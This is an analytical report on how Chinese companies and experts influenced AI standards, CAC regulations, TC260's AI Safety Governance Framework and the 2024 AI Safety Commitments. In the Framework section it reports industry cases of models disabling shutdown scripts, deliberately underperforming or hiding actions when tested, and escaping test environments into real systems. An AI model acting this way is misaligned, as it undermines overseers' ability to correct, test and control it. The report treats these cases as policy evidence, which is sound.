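More duties were removed than added, but counting clauses overstates how much the burden fell. Some of the deleted duties may continue under the filing rules, which still allow simple registration only for apps that call a filed model. The provincial office can also ask for signatures on a safety report even if no standard mentions them.

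The new duties are fairly demanding. Backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model behave differently when a certain input appears, can be hard to find. Developers of models on phones must provide keyword filtering and keep safety logs even when the device is offline, then update the filter when it reconnects. The final standard also has a much longer appendix on assessment, which explains which records to inspect and what result to expect for almost every requirement. The appendix is only for reference, but it means more paperwork for developers.

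CSET's English translation of the final standard makes one rule look stricter than it is. It requires a developer that trains on personal information to obtain consent "and" comply with other circumstances laid down in law. The Chinese text uses "or", so a developer can rely on another lawful ground instead of consent.

### Why the changes do not reveal who caused them

The deletion of the chip clause is the most suggestive evidence of company influence, though companies may well have argued on both sides. Under the clause, developers were to assess whether their chip supply was continuous and stable. Developers that relied on American chips under export controls had a motive to oppose it, because the assessment would have been awkward for them. But Huawei, which sells its own AI chips, and Enflame, which designs AI chips, are named on both lists of drafters, and they had reason to keep a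 clause that made domestic chips more attractive.

Officials could also have removed the clause for their own reasons. Chip supply is more a matter of industrial policy than of chatbot safety, and they may have preferred to deal with it elsewhere. The clause was still in the May 2024 draft, so someone deleted it during the revision, expert review or approval that followed, but the published texts do not show which.

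The clauses on filed models, long-term risks and signatures were removed earlier, between February and May 2024. The record is even thinner for these changes, because the May draft leaves the list of drafting organisations blank, so it doesn't show whether DeepSeek had already joined or Zhipu had already left. The standard's legal form could explain the removals without any lobbying, because a voluntary national standard is an odd place for rules about what must be submitted to the authorities and who must sign it.

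Oppo and Lenovo, which make phones and computers, both joined the list for the version that introduced rules on devices. They may have proposed those rules, or TC260 could equally have planned the rules first and then looked for companies that understood devices.

The May 2024 draft included the 90 percent pass rate only in a reference appendix, which suited developers that wanted flexibility. The final standard made it a requirement again, so if developers asked to keep it voluntary, they did not succeed. Some developers whose models passed easily may even have supported the requirement, because weaker competitors would find it harder to meet.

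The softened rule on errors in the October 2023 draft is probably the best evidence of expert influence. The original rule was technically impossible to meet, which people who build models would have noticed at once, and the change came after a public consultation. This suggests that technical advice reached the drafters, but it doesn't show that the advice came from a company, because any competent university scientist could have made the same objection.

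### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Long-term risks were dropped from the draft standard in May 2024 but included that September in the first version of TC260's non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 has published a new version every September since, and the framework's coverage of loss of control (AI escaping human direction) has grown a great deal.

The English text of *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0 (TC260)* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, has a single clause on the risk that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. The clause is the last of three "ethical risks", after discrimination and disruption of the social order. The two matching technical measures concern discrimination and emergency controls for AI in key sectors, and neither is aimed specifically at this danger.

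Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2025, added a third category of risk for the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. It also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, based on where and how widely people use a system and how capable it is, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*.

*Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, published in May 2026 by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, quotes an analyst who cites version 2.0 as one sign that AI safety has "risen much higher on the agenda". The analyst mainly credits advances in the technology, but also groups within China that raised the issue and won some attention from leaders. Those groups may include company researchers, academics and state laboratories. In the analyst's view, the government had not yet made up its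 mind about AI safety.

Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 replaced the national cyber-emergency centre as organiser, again under CAC guidance. It names two participants, the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's data and technology support centre, and mentions companies only as a group, alongside research institutes. It gives far less detail about contributors than the preface to a national standard, and does not show which developer, if any, contributed a particular passage.

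TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) addresses loss of control throughout. It has five governing principles, up from four in version 1.0, and the fifth is to ensure trustworthy use and prevent loss of control. It calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always remains under human control. The framework warns in its preface that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that its speed and direction could go beyond what people can foresee.

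The description of the danger has also become more concrete. Version 1.0 spoke of what AI might do in the future, whereas version 3.0 has a box on behaviour that the industry has already reported:

- Some models refused to shut down and altered or disabled the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or hid what they had done.
- Some broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and entered real outside systems.

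A second box covers models that carry out cyberattacks on their own initiative, and a nine-page appendix explains how to manage the risks of AI agents. The first box attributes its cases to industry reports without naming a model or a company, but it shows that evidence from AI developers, wherever they are based, reached the Framework's drafting group. Developers can influence a state text by publishing what their models did, even without joining the group that drafts it.

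None of this binds developers the way GB/T 45654-2025 does through filing, and that standard still has no test for deception or resistance to shutdown. Its 31 risk types concern the content of a model's answers, so a model could do everything in the first box and still reach a 90 percent pass rate.

That could change if TC260 turns parts of the Framework into standards. After version 2.0 came out, TC260 invited experts to help write a national standard for grading AI applications by risk. SESEC's *National Standards Projects under TC260 as of Apr 2026* (2026) lists a standard on the security classification and grading of AI applications as still being drafted. Company experts who join the drafting group could help decide what puts a system in the highest grade.

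## Company advice on laws and regulations

When the CAC or a ministry prepares a binding regulation, companies usually take part only by commenting on a text or suggesting ideas during consultation. Unlike the drafters of a standard, they do not write the text.

Matt Sheehan's *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) examines how the CAC prepared its first rules on algorithms. The agency has limited technical and legal expertise, so it may consult more than a hundred experts from universities, think tanks and industry on a single regulation. Some offer general ideas or feedback, while others write passages at the agency's request. Sheehan does not say whether any of those writers worked for a company.

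### How companies reach the regulators

The two regulations that Sheehan studied, on recommendation algorithms and on AI-generated media, went through similar steps:

1. A bureau of the CAC wrote a draft with help from outside advisers.
2. The CAC's other bureaus commented on it, and then other ministries did.
3. The CAC published the draft for public comment.
4. The ministries commented on a revised draft.
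5. The CAC issued the final text together with some of those ministries.

Anyone can submit comments at step 3. The comment periods for the generative AI measures of 2023 and the AI companion rules of 2026 each lasted about a month. Outsiders rarely learn what companies wrote. In *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, Sun and Zeng (2023) had to infer the likely content of the 2023 comments from public statements by industry figures and lawyers.

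Closed meetings and workshops can begin long before regulators publish draft rules. In 2019 the CAC had the AIIA set up a committee on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The committee held workshops with leading platform companies and drafted a self-discipline pledge for the industry. In January 2020 it asked companies to describe their software for making or detecting deepfakes and to send in recommendations. The CAC published draft rules on the subject only two years later, so companies had an early chance to influence how officials understood the problem.

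Some companies also have research institutes that publish on policy. In May 2020 the Tencent Research Institute argued that "deepfake" was an unscientific name for all AI-generated media and gave the technology a bad reputation. It proposed "deep synthesis" instead, a phrase that had never appeared in Chinese state media. The CAC used the new term in its draft rules of January 2022 and in the final version that November.

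This is probably the best-documented case of a company influencing a binding Chinese AI rule, because the term was rare enough to trace, but Sheehan could not establish how it reached the drafters. Tencent's lobbyists may have pressed for it, or officials may have picked it up from the wider debate. The report may also have hurt Tencent's interests, because it described many uses of AI besides face-swapping and the regulation covered those too, including AI-generated text.

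Seats in the legislature and in the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, a political advisory body, are a more formal channel. Premier Li Qiang submitted the annual *Report on the Work of the Government* (Li, 2026) to the legislature's deputies for deliberation and to the advisory body's members for comment. A company founder who is a deputy can therefore vote, while one on the advisory body can only give an opinion. Neither seat gives a founder much say over the CAC's regulations, which the legislature does not vote on.

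### Meetings with Li Qiang and Xi Jinping

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting at which Li Qiang asked for opinions on that year's draft Government Work Report, which sets out the government's priorities. Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025) describes the guests as experts, entrepreneurs and representatives of fields such as education, health and sport. According to Geopolitechs, Liang was the only guest from a company that builds large language models. The others included two bankers, a university's party secretary and a champion gymnast.

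DeepSeek released its R1 model on the day of the meeting, so officials must have noticed and invited the company before R1's worldwide success. MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, attended the equivalent meeting in January 2026, where the draft five-year plan was also discussed. Zhang Yushuo reports in *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan* that Yan was only the second guest from an AI company, after Liang. The head of CAICT, a state think tank, was among the other eight speakers and had the same opportunity as Yan to comment on AI.

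Liang also attended Xi Jinping's meeting with entrepreneurs on 17 February 2025, according to BRICS Africa Channel's *Igniting the Engine*. That meeting dealt with private business in general, whereas Li's guests discussed a particular draft. An invitation to either meeting is a sign of official favour and gives a founder rare access to the country's leaders, but it is weak evidence of influence. The draft is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether anything Liang suggested changed it.

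### The generative AI measures of 2023

Regulations are easier to check because the CAC publishes both the draft and the final text. It released draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023 and issued the final version with six other bodies that July. The table compares Huang, Toner and colleagues' (2023) translation of the draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, with the final text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023).

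| Subject | April 2023 draft | July 2023 final text | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI not offered to the public | Unclear whether covered | Exempt | Lower |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Must take effective measures to improve accuracy | Lower |
| Training data | Must ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity | Must take effective measures to improve them | Lower |
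| Security assessment | All public services | Only services that can sway public opinion or mobilise people | Lower |
| Overreliance and addiction | Must protect all users | Must protect minors | Lower |
| Users' real identities | Must collect them | No clause | Lower, unless another law applies |
| Fines under the measures themselves | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | None | Lower |
| Illegal output | Must prevent a repeat within three months | Must correct the model and report to the authorities | Mixed |
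| Company secrets seen by inspectors | No clause | Inspectors must keep them confidential | More protection for companies |

Most of the changes helped developers. For example, officials relaxed the demand that developers guarantee the truth and accuracy of their data. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* (2026) describes this change inaccurately, reporting that the draft required all training data to reflect "core socialist values". The draft applied that phrase to what a model generates, and the final measures kept it.

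There is some evidence that companies lobbied for these changes. In a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan write that large companies, particularly Baidu, "quietly lobbied" for a softer text. The newspaper article they cite cannot be evidence of this, because it is about the launch of Baidu's chatbot and was published on 16 March 2023, almost four weeks before the draft came out. Singer and Sheehan may have learned of the lobbying in some other way.

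Alice Zhu, a lawyer who has represented Alibaba, told The New York Times that some influential technology companies had lobbied successfully while policies were still in draft. Zhu is well placed to know, but the article does not link her remark to a particular clause. Sun and Zeng report that industry representatives and lawyers questioned whether developers could guarantee the accuracy of training data taken from the open internet. The CAC then relaxed the accuracy requirement.

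Academics also asked for changes. Seven Chinese scholars suggested limiting the security assessment to services that can actually sway public opinion or mobilise people, and Article 17 of the final measures does this. Sun and Zeng described the proposal before the final version came out, so the scholars weren't claiming credit afterwards. Companies also had good reason to want this change and may have asked for it privately.

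Rivalry between agencies could also explain some of the revision. The CAC issued the draft alone, but the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, was the second signatory on the final text. Singer and Sheehan treat the order of signatories as a measure of bureaucratic influence. They say the NDRC's growing role offset the CAC's focus on control. The final text also has new articles on chips, computing resources and public data, subjects handled by agencies that promote industry. Those agencies may have added these articles on their own initiative or at the request of companies they support.

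Officials would have had good reason to soften the draft even if no company had complained. At a Politburo meeting on 28 April 2023, during the public comment period, Xi called for attention to general-purpose AI, an environment that favours innovation, and the prevention of risks. An official Q&A on the measures cites this instruction as the first reason for issuing them. The economy was also weak, and ChatGPT had shown that Chinese developers were behind.

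Regulators could also leave some of the detail to standards. A vague duty to improve training data is easier for them to accept if a standard will later define what counts as compliance. FPF, an American privacy think tank, notes that between May and July 2023 TC260 published lists of 48 planned national standards, three of them on generative AI.

The leaders' interest in growth is the most convincing explanation for the general direction of the changes, but it does not explain the choice of clauses. Officials still had to learn which duties developers could not meet. Companies and outside experts were both telling them, and the published texts do not show whose advice they followed.

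### The AI companion rules of 2026

The CAC's next major draft on chatbots went through a similar revision. The draft, published on 27 December 2025, covered services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, such as MiniMax's companion app Xingye. The consultation closed on 25 January 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The CAC and four other agencies issued the final rules on 10 April, effective 15 July (Chen, 2026, *New Rules to Regulate Human-like AI Interactive Services*).

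Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026) finds that the scope narrowed between the two versions, from all "human-like" AI to services that provide "continuous emotional interaction", with exceptions for tools such as tutoring bots and productivity assistants.

The change in scope was probably smaller than that description suggests. The draft's Chinese wording, which the law firm Han Kun quotes in its commentary, covered only services that both simulate human traits and interact emotionally with users, although Mayer Brown (2026), another law firm, summarises the conditions as "and/or". The draft therefore already excluded tools that imitated a person without emotional interaction. The final rules added the word "continuous" and spelled out the exceptions, which gives companies more certainty about products near the boundary.

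The change to the rule on emergencies was more substantial. The draft required a human to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, such as when a user expressed suicidal thoughts. A provider with millions of users would have needed trained staff on call day and night. The final rules instead require providers to take "necessary intervention measures", including offering help, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact. This is cheaper for companies, but a user in crisis may not get to talk to a person.

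The rules for children became stricter in the final version, which bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors and requires parental consent for users under 14. It also replaces a single "minor mode" with several modes for different age groups.

Chen He, a data compliance manager at a securities firm, predicted that AI companies would "collectively raise concerns" about the draft AI companion regulations and that the final version would differ considerably from the draft, as in 2023. Jeffrey Ding translated Chen He's commentary in ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*.

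Chen He was particularly concerned about training data. The national standard for generative AI services lets companies train on users' conversations by default, as long as the opt-out is at most four clicks away. The companion draft would have required separate consent. Far fewer people would probably agree if an app such as ByteDance's Doubao had to ask them directly, and companies would lose data they use to improve their models. Ding expected officials to weaken another rule requiring training data to reflect core socialist values. Concordia AI does not list a change to either rule, although it had correctly predicted that requirements difficult to carry out at scale would be removed.

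The Geopolitechs blog post *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* reported "heated discussion" of the draft in China's AI community. According to Ding, the blogger is an analyst at a large Chinese technology company. Company staff can thus join the public debate without appearing as company representatives, which makes independent commentary harder to distinguish from corporate advocacy.

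This evidence shows that companies had a motive to seek changes and that informed observers expected them to try. It is weaker than the evidence for 2023, when the seven scholars' proposal could be matched to a clause. Concordia AI does not name a company or scholar who asked for any of the 2026 changes. The stricter rules for children also make it less likely that companies simply got what they wanted, since the rules restrict what companion apps can sell. Companies may have opposed them and lost, or decided that fighting the human-takeover duty was more important.

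The other explanations from 2023 apply again. The CAC published the draft alone but issued the final version with the NDRC, MIIT, the police ministry and the market regulator. The final rules have a chapter on "service promotion and regulation", where the draft had only "service regulation", and they encourage more uses, including childcare. The NDRC and MIIT could well have wanted these changes. Xi told officials in late January 2026 that AI was as transformative as the steam engine but must not "spiral out of control", according to The New York Times. Rules that are easier on companies and stricter about children fit both parts of that message, but many other texts would too.

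### Research on who shapes the rules

In a 2023 Carnegie Endowment paper, Sheehan introduces a four-layer "policy funnel" to explain how China makes AI regulations, and rejects the common view that top leaders dictate them. Events in the economy and society create a need for a regulation, and party ideology and Xi's views limit the acceptable responses. Academics, journalists and companies then compete to propose solutions, and the bureaucracy turns some of these into a text. The order varies in practice, and ideas often move back and forth between the layers.

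Companies do not always win the competition to influence regulation. In September 2020 a Chinese magazine described how the algorithms of the delivery apps Meituan and Ele.me drove riders to run red lights to meet their deadlines. The article drew on years of work by Chinese sociologists and caused a public outcry. The CAC's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms then required companies to protect workers whose schedules and pay depend on algorithms. Advisers who helped draft the rules told Sheehan that the article and outcry were the reason for this clause. An engineering manager at one of the delivery companies said that changing the algorithm became a top priority.

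Sheehan also infers that the antitrust authority asked for the ban on using algorithms for monopolistic practices, because the ban was missing from the draft and appeared in the final version, which the authority had joined as a signatory. The inference is reasonable, but the testimony about the delivery workers is stronger evidence because it comes from people who were involved. Similar interviews about the 2023 and 2026 changes could answer questions that the texts don't.

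Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, puts more weight on the state's own interest in AI. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024), she argues that the Chinese government has little commitment to strict regulation because it is also the industry's policymaker, investor, supplier and customer. It funds AI companies, gives some of them access to government data and buys products such as facial recognition. By her account, companies can get lenient rules without much lobbying because the officials who write them also want the industry to grow.

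Zhang therefore reads the 2023 measures partly as a signal to companies and investors that the government supports AI. Besides imposing duties, the measures also help ministries, local governments and businesses to coordinate. She concludes that such laws offer the public little protection. The companion rules fit this reading less well, because their new restrictions for children give the industry no obvious benefit. Zhang also acknowledges a strict requirement in China's regulation, which was the first in the world to make generative AI services undergo a security assessment before launch.

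The two accounts are compatible. Zhang's explains why the final texts tend to be easier on companies than the drafts, and Sheehan's explains how a particular word or clause gets in. They differ on how much a company's advice matters. If Zhang is right, the 2023 measures would have become softer even if Baidu had done nothing.

### The unfinished AI law

Scholars have so far written several drafts of a general AI law for China. In 2023 the State Council announced that it would work towards such a law, and a team from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a proposal that August, according to DigiChina's *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law*. A group based at the China University of Political Science and Law wrote a second.

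A third group, from Nanjing University, followed on 9 April 2026 with a text of 13 pages, compared with about 30 for each of the others. It leaves most of the detail to later regulations, but would still ban some uses of AI, such as manipulating minors, and impose duties on developers, providers and users.

The government seems to be in no hurry to pass an AI law. Singer and Sheehan say that it delayed the law as part of its turn towards growth. The legislature added a clause on AI when it revised the Cybersecurity Law, but the clause created no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*. In April 2026, two articles in state media argued that a single AI law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology.

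Zhang Linghan, the lead author of the second scholars' draft, disputes that the effort has stalled. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*, she expects lawmakers to add AI provisions to other laws, such as the road traffic law, as they revise them. Concordia AI covered expert drafts again in its regular briefing in October 2026.

Concordia AI describes all three groups as legal scholars and mentions no company staff among them. Company experts may have commented privately, but there is no public evidence that they helped write any of the drafts. They may be able to reach Zhang Linghan, who drafted GB/T 45654-2025 with them.

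## The AI Safety Commitments of December 2024 and what followed

Seventeen Chinese companies signed the AI Safety Commitments, six promises about how they would manage the risks of their models. Concordia AI, in *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), dates the announcement to 24 December 2024 and considers it the strongest collective position Chinese industry had taken on AI safety.

The AI Safety Commitments are voluntary public promises that companies make about their own conduct, and the law does not punish a company for breaking them. A rule binds every company it covers, and a standard is usually specific enough to test against, like the 90 percent pass rate in GB/T 45654-2025. The companies promise to test their models "rigorously" before release, but the commitments set no minimum number of tests and no pass mark. An outsider who found a dangerous flaw in a model could not prove from the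 flaw alone that its developer had broken the promise.

### Who wrote the text and who signed it

CAICT researched, drafted and published the commitments through the AIIA, according to CAICT's January 2026 report. Yu Xiaohui heads CAICT and is also secretary-general of the AIIA. The commitments use "we" for the companies, but CAICT's report does not mention any company drafters. AIIA members may have commented on a draft, though neither the report nor the published text records this.

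The English version of the AIIA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists the first signatories by legal name, so DeepSeek appears as "DeepQuest" and MiniMax as "Xiyu". The 17 companies are:

- developers of large models: Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, DeepSeek, Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI and ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine
- older AI companies: SenseTime, Megvii, iFlytek and Fourth Paradigm
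- companies in finance, security and telecommunications: Ant Group, 360, China Mobile and China Telecom's AI subsidiary

Five more companies had joined by July 2025: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the equipment maker ZTE. CAICT still counted 22 signatories in January 2026. Moonshot AI, which was not one of them, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, so companies evidently do not have to sign to launch a leading model in China.

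The list does not name a person for any company. A chief scientist may have studied the commitments before a company signed, or a government-relations office may have handled the matter alone. A company's signature is therefore weak evidence of what its researchers believe about risk.

More is known about who spoke for Zhipu when it signed the Seoul Commitments in May 2024. In a statement for the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), its chief executive, Zhang Peng, called for strong safety measures to align AI with human values. The statement shows that the company's leadership publicly supported the commitments, but not who in the company had examined them.

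### The six promises

Each company promises to appoint a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialised teams, define "realistic" risk baselines (the level of risk it will accept), and manage risk from development to use. It also promises "appropriate" safety measures for open-source projects. These measures matter because a developer cannot recall a model's weights once they are published, even if someone later finds a dangerous use for them.

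Under the testing clause, experts must red-team a model (attack it to find its weaknesses) before the company releases or updates it. For large models, the priorities are general reasoning and decision-making, and performance in fields such as healthcare, finance and law. The clause does not mention weapons or cyberattacks.

**Data.** Companies will look for poisoned training data, which someone has altered to make a model misbehave. They will also encrypt business data and prevent models from revealing trade secrets or users' private information.

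Companies will monitor the hardware and software that run their models, test this infrastructure for weaknesses and prepare for emergencies. A cloud provider would need to do most of this anyway to keep its business customers.

Under the transparency commitment, companies promise to disclose their safety practices and tell the public about a model's abilities, limits and possible risks. They can do this in model documentation or service agreements, so they do not have to publish a separate safety report.

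**Research.** Companies promise to study risks, including bias and "uncontrollable elements", in new applications such as AI agents and robots, and to share their findings. They also promise to develop AI that helps with society's most pressing problems.

Some of these promises, such as having a safety team, are easy to check. But words such as "realistic" and "appropriate" leave each company to decide how much protection is enough.

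### How the Seoul Commitments differ

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul Commitments on 21 May 2024. The first 16 signatories came from several regions and included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Samsung and Zhipu.

| Subject | AI Safety Commitments | Seoul Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Convener | CAICT, through the AIIA | British and South Korean governments |
| First signatories | 17 companies, all Chinese | 16 companies, one of them Chinese |
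| Responsibility inside the company | Named leader and specialised teams | Accountable governance structures |
| Testing | Red-teaming before release or update | Red-teaming and a published method for measuring severe risks |
| Limit on risk | "Realistic" baselines | Thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable |
| If the risk remains too high | No stated consequence | Do not develop or deploy the model |
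| Open-source models | Appropriate safety measures | No specific promise |
| Data and infrastructure | Detailed promises | Less detailed |
| Main document to publish | None specified | A safety framework |
| Deadline | None | The Paris summit of February 2025 |

Suppose a company decides that it would be intolerable for its model to help a novice make a biological weapon. Its tests show that the model can do so, and added safeguards do not solve the problem. Under the Seoul Commitments, the company must not release the model. The Chinese text requires the company to have set a baseline and tested the model, but contains no explicit promise to stop.

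Under the Seoul commitments, each company also sets its own threshold, taking advice from trusted parties, including its home government where appropriate. A lenient company could choose a threshold that its models are unlikely to reach.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at first. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers had approached other Chinese companies before the summit. By early 2025 Concordia AI counted three Chinese signatories. MiniMax was on the longer list that the British government published on 7 February, three days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025).

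### Did Seoul inspire the Chinese text?

Singer argues that the Seoul Commitments directly inspired the AI Safety Commitments. Both contain promises on red-teaming, transparency and safety research, sometimes in identical language. Both are also framed as industry self-regulation, although governments or state bodies organized them.

Singer sees this as part of a pattern. In 2023, China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration, the joint statement of the first international AI safety summit. Singer thinks a governance idea lasts longer in China if officials can trace it to Chinese roots, so a Chinese version prepares the way for joining an international one.

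The shared wording makes it likely that CAICT's drafters had read the Seoul text, which had been public for seven months. They may also have drawn on similar promises that American companies made to the White House in 2023. CAICT was reading other Western documents too. When it asked signatories to report on their work in early 2025, it referred them to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the companies' plans for dealing with dangerous abilities in their models.

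If the drafters worked from the Seoul text, they left out its most demanding part, the thresholds. Singer suggests that strict thresholds would have looked too restrictive while the government was trying to show that it supported AI and economic growth. Companies may also have preferred to leave them out, but no published draft shows that a company asked CAICT to remove one. CAICT's January 2026 report also omits the thresholds, summarising the Seoul Commitments as a promise to complete specified tests before release.

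The Chinese commitments include a promise on open-source models because DeepSeek, Alibaba and other signatories compete internationally by publishing their weights, which makes the subject more important to them than to companies that keep their weights private. The signatories acknowledge the risk, but the promise does not require any company to withhold a model.

### Could the pledge lead to binding rules?

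The AIIA's work on algorithms and deepfakes in 2019 and 2020, including its self-discipline pledge, came before binding rules on both subjects. Singer says the AIIA's recommendations formed the foundation of those rules, and that the 2024 commitments could also foreshadow state policy.

The order of events supports Singer, but "foundation" is too strong a word for the rules as a whole. The protection for delivery workers, for example, had another origin. The CAC had asked for the AIIA's work, and it may also have been planning to regulate the subject already and have used the pledge to learn what companies could do.

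The 2024 commitments came from bodies under MIIT, and there is no sign that the CAC commissioned them. An industry standard therefore seems a more likely next step than a CAC regulation. The main subjects of the 2026 AI companion rules, emotional dependence and the protection of minors, do not appear in the pledge, so the rules are weak evidence that the pledge shaped new regulation.

CAICT is already leading work on an industry standard for managing the risks of AI systems. The standard covers a company's staff organisation, procedures and risk controls, much like the commitment on safety teams. In March 2025, MIIT's AI committee, whose secretariat CAICT hosts, published a draft plan for standards on governance, infrastructure, data and models. Concordia AI reports that the committee aimed to finish the standards in two to three years.

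The overlap does not prove the standards come from the pledge, because these are obvious subjects for any AI safety standards. But if CAICT turns the promises into requirements, companies that signed a vague text in 2024 could eventually face specific tests based on it.

### What companies disclosed in July 2025

CAICT asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for safety tests. It planned to collect good practices that other companies could follow.

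In July, 18 companies disclosed their work, and CAICT and the AIIA published 43 practices on a website. According to CAICT, the practices cover all six promises and include team structures, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. The report does not name the 18 companies. Four of the 22 signatories had therefore disclosed nothing by then, or more if some of the 18 were not signatories.

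Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) on that summer's World AI Conference found the disclosures generic, with little detail about individual companies' practices. That limits their use as evidence. If a company says it has a red-teaming process, readers still need to know what the testers tried, what they found and whether the company delayed a release as a result.

CAICT had not independently confirmed the disclosures either. In January 2026 it proposed that industry could use trials and work with outside testers to make sure companies' disclosures were true and their measures effective. The AIIA's safety benchmark, which it started with more than 30 organisations, now has over a million test items. A good score would support a company's claim that its model resists attacks, but would not show that a safety team had the power to stop a release.

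CAICT's report describes some companies' practices in more detail:

- Tencent and Alibaba have set up internal bodies for AI safety governance.
- China Mobile has issued internal guidelines on risks in infrastructure, services and applications.
- Tencent's Zhuque Lab has built a tool that checks 30 types of AI component for known weaknesses.
- iFlytek inspects the code of its training platform and tests the interfaces through which customers use its models.
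- Ant Group has added filters to its financial assistant that check users' intentions and the subject and emotional tone of a conversation.

These measures fit the commitments, but the report gives no dates for most of them, so some may be older than the pledge. Ordinary business needs could also explain them, since a bank, for example, would be unlikely to buy a financial assistant that gave customers dangerous advice. CAICT thanks Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu, China Mobile and others for helping with the report, and their staff may have supplied some of the examples. The report gives no example of a safety measure by DeepSeek or Zhipu.

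The request for disclosures gave company experts a more useful role than the signing did. CAICT learns from their reports what developers already do and what they find practical. It could use this information when drafting standards, which might then require little more than large companies already do. This route to influence is plausible but so far undocumented.

### The July 2025 version and the dispute over DeepSeek

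At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, CAICT presented a revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, together with representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID, another government-affiliated think tank. All four organisations belong to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network that describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes.

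CnAISDA started in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit. Its eight founding members are Peking University, Tsinghua, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, three state-backed laboratories, CAICT and CCID. None is a commercial AI developer. The network's leaders include Wei Kai of CAICT, who is also secretary-general of MIIT's AI standards committee.

*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls the network's emergence a pivotal moment for China's governance of advanced AI. But their later article based on that paper, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (AI Frontiers, 2025), notes that the network had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. It worked mainly on international dialogue and was not yet set up to test models itself. An NDRC official confirmed in July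 that the government supported the network.

The revised text left the first five promises unchanged and added a seventh on international cooperation. The research promise first mentioned "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and robots, but the revised version refers to preventing the misuse of AI in "high-risk scenarios". Concordia AI sees slightly more emphasis on the risks of advanced AI in the revision, but notes that the text never defines them.

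The new wording focuses more on people misusing AI and less on AI that humans cannot control. Yu Xiaohui warned at the same session that advanced AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, so CAICT's leadership was evidently considering serious dangers. The revised text still has no threshold at which a company must stop. CnAISDA's founding document had called for early-warning thresholds for catastrophic risks, so the idea was already acceptable to the network's members, at least in international discussions.

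AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek and other important companies were "conspicuously absent" from this "second round of commitments". Their absence would matter if other companies had signed again and DeepSeek had refused. The opposing view is that the July text was a plan for later work, and companies had not yet been asked to sign it.

CAICT's July 2025 notice describes the Framework as an initiative by CnAISDA's members and lists no company signatories. DeepSeek's absence therefore appears to be no different from that of Alibaba, Huawei and every other developer. CAICT's January 2026 report also gives the number of signatories only for the December 2024 commitments and mentions the Framework separately.

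However, the notice does not fully support describing the Framework as a work plan. The text contains seven promises and is presented as a code of conduct. CAICT says it will work with "signatory companies" to carry it out through disclosures and testing, but does not say whether it means those that signed in 2024 or those that would sign the new version. CAICT may have approached some of them privately.

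Defenders of DeepSeek also say that it was among the companies that disclosed their practices that month. CAICT's report and notice do not confirm this, because neither names the 18 companies. DeepSeek signed the original commitments, but it is unclear whether it reported on them.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades leading AI companies on safety about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives overall grades for summer 2026 and for the previous edition in December 2025.

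| Company | December 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |

The scores run from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+. Anthropic had the best summer result, a C+ with 2.66. Some developers outside China also got poor grades. Elon Musk's xAI and the French company Mistral both failed, and Mistral scored below DeepSeek.

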